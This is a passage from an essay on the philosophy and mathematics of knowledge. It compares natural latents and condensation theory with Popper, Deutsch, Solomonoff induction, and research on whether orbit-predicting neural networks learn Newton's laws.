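Each of the two cameras facing each other across the room sends one bit that shows whether the vase is on the table and one bit of its own random noise. Alice's latent is the state of the vase. It is a natural latent because each camera shows it and, once it is known, only the cameras' unrelated noise remains.

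| Bob's latent | Does it mediate? | Does it determine the state of the vase? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The vase, with 0 and 1 swapped | Yes | Yes |
| The vase and the first camera's noise | Yes | Yes |
| The first camera's noise alone | No | No |

If Alice's latent were the vase and the first camera's noise, it would mediate but not be redundant. Bob's latent might be the vase alone, and he could not work out the noise from that, so Alice would have no guarantee that he could work out her latent from his.

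Real sensors are rarely exact, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. If mediation fails by at most ε_med bits, and either observable leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most

ε_med + 2ε_red

bits. Suppose that each camera misreports the vase 1 per cent of the time, independently of the other. A single camera then leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the vase, so Bob's latent leaves at most 0.16 bits. Someone who guessed the state of the vase from Bob's latent would be wrong at most about 8 per cent of the time.

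Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The majorities in the two batches nearly always agree unless the coin is almost fair, so knowing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The formula then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

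The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a more familiar example. Any sizeable portion of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, one portion gives almost no further information about a distant one. But many pairs of observables have no natural latent. Two single flips of the biased coin are related because both depend on its bias, but neither flip is enough to work out the bias. An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be calculated from either observable alone and the observables are independent once that quantity is known.

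The guarantee therefore requires more than accurate predictions. Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, and Bob's model must contain latents that explain the whole connection between the two parts. Even then, the theorem shows only that a translation exists, and Alice and Bob still have to find out which words refer to which latents. The guarantee is also limited to cases where Alice's latent is a function of X₁ alone, so in the exact case she could calculate it from her own observations without consulting Bob.

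### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, extends agreement from a single latent to a whole system of concepts. In *Condensation*, a review of Eisenstat's paper, Demski (2025) explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Guests arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the guest's questions. The aim is to keep the pile of fetched notebooks as small as possible, whatever the guest asks.

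Ordinary compression minimises the total amount of text, but Demski points out that the shortest program for some data may be an incomprehensible mess. Demski's *Condensation and Relevance* (2026) describes the advantage of condensed data as "local relevance", meaning a small part of the data is enough to answer a typical question.

In the mathematical version, the questions are variables X₁ to X_n, called the givens, and the notebooks are latent variables. Each latent Y_A is tagged with a set A of givens. The basic rule in *Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) is that the latents tagged with a given must together be enough to reconstruct it. For example, if the given is the word "cat", a latent that records only that the topic is animals isn't enough, because it doesn't distinguish "cat" from "dog".

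For a set B of questions, the score is

Σ H(Y_A | all latents whose tags include A and more),

where the sum runs over every latent with at least one tag in B, and H is entropy in bits. The condition after the bar is there because the clerk always fetches a general notebook along with a more specific one, so the specific one needn't repeat its contents. The score can never be lower than the entropy of the answers, H(X_B). If it equals this minimum for every set of questions, the condensation is perfect.

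With the two cameras, the clerk could use several filing systems:

| Notebooks | First camera only | Second camera only | Both cameras |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything in one notebook | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| One notebook for each camera | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| One for the vase, one for each camera's noise | 2 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| Entropy of the answers | 2 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |

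Only the system with a separate notebook for the vase is perfect. Predictive accuracy is no reason to prefer it to the other two, because all three contain exactly the same information about the frames.

Eisenstat's theorem states that for any two perfect condensations of the same givens, a latent in one, together with all the more general latents above it, determines the matching group in the other, and vice versa. The theorem is about groups because a single notebook may not determine its counterpart. For example, Alice's notebook for the first camera might record the noise bit, while Bob's records whether the noise bit equals the vase bit. Each can work out what the other has written only by also using the notebook for the vase.

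The agreement between natural latents is a special case. If Λ is natural for a set of givens, we can put Λ in a notebook with every tag and give each X_i its own notebook. The score for a set B of questions is then H(Λ) plus the sum of H(X_i | Λ) over the givens in B. This sum equals H(Λ, X_B) by mediation, and H(Λ, X_B) equals H(X_B) by redundancy, so the condensation is perfect.

Condensation also covers cases where no natural latent exists. We get such a case by adding a lamp that the first two cameras see and a third camera that sees only the vase. The vase alone doesn't mediate between all three cameras, because the lamp still connects the first two. The vase and lamp together are not redundant, because the third camera doesn't show the lamp. A perfect condensation still exists, with one notebook for the vase that has all three tags and another for the lamp that has two.

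Perfect condensation isn't always possible either, and Demski adds that sometimes it can't even be approximated. Suppose two switches control a lamp that is on when exactly one switch is up, and each switch is up half the time. Any two of these three givens (the two switches and the lamp) are independent, but together they determine the third. With three separate notebooks, answering all three questions takes 3 bits, when 2 would be enough. A single notebook needs only 2 bits, but then answering any one question takes 2 bits instead of 1.

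Eisenstat has a more general theorem for imperfect condensations, which limits how much uncertainty one system leaves about the other. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) looks for realistic cases where this limit is small. One of his examples uses dice with unknown biases, where each given is the sum of two rolls from different dice. A die's bias can be inferred only from many sums together. The biases form what he calls an almost perfect condensation if each die contributes to enough sums and no two dice contribute to nearly the same ones. He describes agreement theorems for such systems but doesn't prove them there, and he wants less artificial examples.

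He also expects that some translations will not be word for word. Suppose two people summarise a random walk by recording its position at a few times, then at more times in between, and so on, but choose different times. A position in one summary may have no counterpart in the other, although a few of the other's positions nearly determine it.

According to Demski, Eisenstat finds Wentworth's approach too objective because it suggests there is one correct way to describe the world. Eisenstat wants to explain what agents have in common without assuming this. Demski observes that the mathematics of condensation doesn't yet reflect this difference, because under its conditions the right latents are also unique, apart from relabelling. He also finds the rule about fetching every tagged notebook artificial, and notes that the theory accounts for the effort of retrieving information but not of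 thinking about it.

### Facts that neither agent has a word for

Both theories can recover some facts that neither agent has singled out. Suppose Alice's only latent combines the state of the vase with the first camera's noise, and Bob's combines it with the second camera's noise. Neither agent has a separate variable for the vase, and neither latent determines the other. But both latents mediate between the cameras, so by Wentworth and Lorell's theorem both determine the natural latent, which is the state of the vase. A third person could calculate that state from either model and name it.

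The theories can't recover the difference between the diamond and a perfect picture of it from the camera's frames. An exact natural latent is a function of the observations, so it has the same value in any two worlds where the observations are identical. Condensation allows latents that the givens don't determine, and Demski values this as a way to represent concepts that nobody could previously define. But these latents worsen the score. If the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the diamond, a notebook that recorded which of the two was in front of the camera would contain about half a bit of information that didn't help answer any question about the frames, so a perfect condensation would leave it out.

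The result can change if both agents predict more than the frames. Suppose Alice and Bob also predict the reading of a scale under the pedestal and what an inspector would find there. If the scale and the inspector each reveal whether the diamond is present, and nothing else connects them, the diamond's presence is a natural latent for those two observables. Someone still has to choose observables that a thief can't fake as easily as the frames.

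Demski prefers to think of the givens in condensation as questions of interest rather than raw observations, so "is the diamond in the vault?" could be one of them. Alice and Bob would then have to understand the question the same way and agree on how its answer relates to everything else they predict. So if a fact leaves no trace in their shared observations, they would need a common word for it before condensation could help them translate what they know about it.

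## Knowledge as explanation

Condensation starts from a list of questions somebody wants to answer, whereas Solomonoff's predictor starts from observations. The philosopher Karl Popper thought all inquiry starts from a problem, as condensation does. In his view, known as critical rationalism, people guess at a solution and then look for observations that could prove the guess wrong. He once opened a lecture in Vienna by telling physics students to take pencil and paper, observe carefully, and write down what they observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. In the room with the vase, too, somebody had to choose a camera over a thermometer and decide where to point it.

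Critical rationalists also deny that anyone extracts theories from data. No table of planetary positions contains a force, so Newton had to guess that there was one. Observations can refute such a guess, but Popper held that they never make it more probable.

Solomonoff induction resembles Popper's account of refutation in that its hypotheses exist before the data, and a program that makes a definite false prediction loses all its weight. In the toy case with four hypotheses, ten 1s raised the probability of "always 1" from 0.55 to 0.94 only because they counted against two of its rivals. Popper would deny that "always 1" had gained support, because he thought a universal law has probability zero on any finite evidence. Physics Today's review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, a later book by Popper's follower David Deutsch, calls the denial of induction "deeply problematic" if it means that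 evidence can't make a law more probable. By Bayes' rule, evidence can make a law more probable if the prior gives that law some weight, as the universal prior does for every computable law.

Solomonoff's defenders can also reply that choosing observations is a job for an agent, not a forecaster. The information-seeking agent comes close to what Popper asked for, because it picks the action from which it expects to learn the most about which of its hypotheses is right.

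### An oracle that explains nothing

Deutsch, a physicist, takes "known" to mean "understood". In *The Theory of Everything*, the first chapter of *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he compares an archive of planetary positions with a formula that reproduces them. The formula covers infinitely more cases, including future ones, but he thinks that someone who memorises it understands the planets no better than someone who memorises the archive. General relativity does provide understanding, because it explains how matter curves space and time, and its predictions are only some of the consequences of that explanation.

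He then imagines that an extraterrestrial scientist gives us an oracle that predicts the result of any experiment but explains nothing. If we described a spaceship and a test flight, the oracle might predict that the ship would explode on takeoff, but we wouldn't know why or what to change. We would also have to design the ship ourselves, because the oracle only predicts the results of experiments that someone has already thought of. It wouldn't give us new theories to test either. Deutsch concludes that the oracle would replace experiments but not theories. He adds that the physical world is already such an oracle, since it gives us the result of any experiment we carry out but doesn't explain it.

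This argument is weaker against AIXI, which doesn't need anyone to suggest a design because it evaluates every possible sequence of actions, including those that build spaceships. If it had the oracle's predictions and a reward for reaching another star, it would build a working ship if its actions could achieve this, without needing an explanation. But nobody could carry out the search. A design that takes only 300 bits to describe is one of about 2 × 10^90 possible designs, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An engineer who knows that a fuel line leaked has only a few changes to try. Without unlimited computation, the oracle's owner needs explanations to decide which questions to ask.

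Deutsch (2016) goes further and argues that strictly explanationless predictions can't exist. To test a theory, people must know which disturbances would spoil the experiment, and the theory has to explain that. Solomonoff's predictor seems to be a counterexample, since log loss counts every frame. If someone bumps the camera, its loss rises by some bits. This works because the predictor predicts the frames themselves. A prediction about the vase would again need an explanation of when the camera shows it reliably.

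### Compression as explanation

Defenders of universal induction reply that a short program that reproduces a large body of data must have captured its regularities, and that an explanation can do no more than this. They add that the mixture already includes every conjecture a computer can express, so Newton's conjecture had some weight before he proposed it.

Two programs that predict the positions of planets provide a test. One stores each planet's starting position and velocity and calculates its path from the Sun's gravity. The other adds up circular motions whose sizes and speeds somebody has fitted to past positions. If the planets don't affect one another, each repeats the same ellipse forever, and enough circles can match it to any precision the telescope has. Suppose the programs have the same output, and the following invented lengths:

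| | Force law | Fitted circles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code for all planets | 1,000 bits | 300 bits |
| Data for each planet | 200 bits | 600 bits |
| Total for one planet | 1,200 bits | 900 bits |
| Total for eight planets | 2,600 bits | 5,100 bits |

With one planet, the program that uses circles is 300 bits shorter, so the predictor gives it nearly all the weight even though it explains nothing. With eight planets, the program that uses the force law is 2,500 bits shorter, because its longer code is needed only once and saves 400 bits of data on every planet. This is the strongest support for treating compression as explanation, since scientists also value a theory for covering many things at once. The force law also improves predictions, because if a ninth planet appears, a predictor that relies on the law has about 200 bits to learn about it instead of 600.

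The two programs differ more when someone asks what would happen if the Sun suddenly lost half its mass. In the force-law program, they can halve the number for the Sun's mass, and running it then shows that a planet on a circular orbit would leave and never return. The program built from circles has no number for the Sun's mass, and no finite set of circles describes a path that goes outwards forever. The mixture contains the force-law program, but it only runs its programs as they are and has no procedure for finding the relevant number and changing it.

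The philosopher Reza Negarestani, in an essay for Glass Bead, objects to equating intelligence with prediction and prediction with compression. He regards simplicity as a practical tool whose significance lies within a particular theory, and argues that a general formula for simplicity removes this context. The table partly supports him, because whether the force law is shorter depends on the machine and on how many planets someone chose to include.

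### Watching and intervening

Questions about the Sun's mass are about interventions, and passive observation often can't settle them. Suppose a machine has a red lamp and a green lamp. Each is on half the time, and the two match 90 per cent of the time. The red lamp may trigger the green one, or the green one may trigger the red.

| | Red causes green | Green causes red |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both on | 45% | 45% |
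| Both off | 45% | 45% |
| Only red on | 5% | 5% |
| Only green on | 5% | 5% |
| Green is on, given that someone sees red on | 90% | 90% |
| Green is on, given that someone switches red on | 90% | 50% |

Both hypotheses give every record of the lamps the same probability, so a predictor that only watches will never learn which is right, or what the red switch does, even after a million observations. Its log loss will still be as low as possible throughout.

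If one of AIXI's actions is to switch on the red lamp, it can find out whether red causes green. Choosing an action doesn't change the weights of its hypotheses, so its predictions conditional on an action are predictions about interventions. If the hypotheses start with equal weights, using the switch once changes the odds to 9 to 5 in favour of "red causes green" when the green lamp is on, and to 5 to 1 against when it is off.

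This answers the causal objection only for things that AIXI's actions can affect. AIXI has no action that halves the Sun's mass, for example. It may also never use the red switch, like the robot that stayed beside its charger. The advantage also depends on the Cartesian boundary. The agent described by Meulemans and colleagues treats its actions as evidence about the world, so it may take its decision to switch on the red lamp as a sign that the green one was already on.

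The same problem arises with physical laws. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance, with a spring-like force that grows in proportion to distance. If the two forces are equal at radius 1, an object launched there at the right speed moves in the same circle under both. No recording of that circle, however long or precise, can show which law applies. If the object is instead released from rest at radius 2, its initial acceleration is a quarter of the radius-1 value under gravity and twice that value under the spring-like force.

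In the example, a sensor measures the radius shortly after the release, when the laws' predictions differ by about 0.138. The sensor's typical error is 0.1. Someone who picks the law whose prediction is closer to a single reading will be wrong about 25 per cent of the time, but averaging ten releases reduces this to about 1.5 per cent. Repeating the circular orbit leaves the error rate at 50 per cent. More data helps only if the two conjectures predict different results for the experiment, and people need to have both in mind to see why radius 2 is worth trying.

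An equation can predict accurately even if all its terms are wrong. In *The Dynamics of Discoverability*, Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026) simulated a simple model of the atmosphere and used a program that searches for equations to fit the data. In one test, they removed every correct term from the list the program could use. On two of five simulations in which the weather settled into a small repeating cycle, the resulting equations still predicted new data from the cycle almost perfectly.

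### A network that predicted orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newtonian mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

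Vafa and colleagues' test measures how the network generalises when it learns a new task from a few examples, without looking inside the network. They made 100 small data sets, each with 100 examples, in which the correct answer depended only on a planet's physical state, such as its position and velocity relative to the Sun. They trained a copy of the network on each set. If the network had organised orbits by their physical states, the copies should have given similar answers for similar states. Often they didn't, and they gave similar answers for very different states.

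The researchers then trained the network to predict the force on each planet. For our solar system, they gave it 1 per cent of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of systems, including one in which the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass. It found Newton's law in all five samples when it used predictions from a simple method that received the true physical states.

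The strange formulas show that the network's predictions don't follow Newton's law, but not that the network calculates anything like a double cosine, because a search of this kind always returns some formula. A light planet's mass also has almost no effect on its orbit, so no one could work out the force from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by rescaling the forces in the solar system test so that the masses no longer mattered, and by giving the network two true forces from each system in the larger test. Another network, trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, also failed.

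The researchers found a possible explanation in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted legal ones. When the researchers then trained one kind of network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves. It had learned enough about the board to predict the next move, and its training on move lists did not require more.

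The test can only compare a network with a theory the researchers specify, so it can't identify an unfamiliar theory the network might have. A small trial with three large language models also gave mostly poor results, but the instructions didn't identify the numbers to predict as forces. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the team was asking only whether AI had so far progressed from prediction to a world model, not whether it could.

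Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reply that the fault lay in the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so the network had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly. They trained new networks on exact coordinates, with some random errors added to make the predictions more stable, and varied how many past positions each network could use. They then measured how accurately a simple formula could read various quantities from the networks' internal activity:

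| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |

When the network uses 100 past positions, it seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Johannes Kepler did, but when it uses only two, it calculates something very close to Newton's force. The reply shows that an ordinary transformer can represent forces. It also supports the critics of prediction, because the networks that used more past positions predicted more accurately. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary for a world model but not sufficient.

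They also chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's laws need no more than that. A network given only two positions can hardly predict the third without working out the acceleration, which in their simulations equals the force. Finding the force inside a network also doesn't show that the network would use it for a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues tested. Theorems about capable agents don't settle the question either, since they apply only to agents that succeed at many goals, and these networks had only one.

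### Knowledge that keeps itself in existence

Deutsch later proposed a definition of knowledge as part of constructor theory, which describes physics in terms of which transformations are possible and which are not. A constructor is anything that can cause a transformation and remain able to cause it again, as a catalyst does. In *Constructor Theory* (2012), knowledge is information that, once it has a physical form in a suitable environment, "tends to cause itself to remain so". This definition doesn't refer to prediction or belief, and Deutsch follows Popper in holding that knowledge can exist without anyone who knows it.

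His main example is DNA. A gene that helps an organism survive and reproduce causes more copies of itself to be made, whereas most altered versions would disappear. A good theory of bridge-building lasts in a similar way, because people keep using and teaching it. A camera's recording of an empty room usually doesn't count as knowledge, however much information it contains, because nothing in it leads anyone to keep it. In *Constructor Theory of Life* (2014), Chiara Marletto argues that if the laws of physics contain no ready-made designs, anything that performs a task accurately and repeatedly must contain this kind of knowledge, as a recipe that can be copied.

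The definition might have measurable consequences. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) suggests looking across many kinds of system for a relationship between how much knowledge a system contains and how well it resists deterioration. Nobody has established this relationship yet, and testing for it would require a way to measure knowledge in a gene or a machine.

The definition also seems to include too much. *The Constructor Theory of Knowledge*, an episode of the podcast The Theory of Anything, discusses a program that makes a robot walk. The program appears to meet Deutsch's definition, but he doesn't regard it as knowledge. False ideas are a harder case. Molnar (2021), who develops Deutsch's view into a "replicator theory of knowledge", accepts that knowledge doesn't have to be justified or true. A chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who doesn't copy it can then count as knowledge,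 because the threat keeps people copying it.

Deutsch can answer that knowledge also has to survive criticism and testing, and that the letter wouldn't survive among people who check whether the bad luck arrives. But it does survive among people who are afraid to check. To deny that the letter is knowledge, he has to say that only the first group is a suitable environment. If his reason is that those people judge ideas by how well they explain things, his definition already depends on an account of good explanation.
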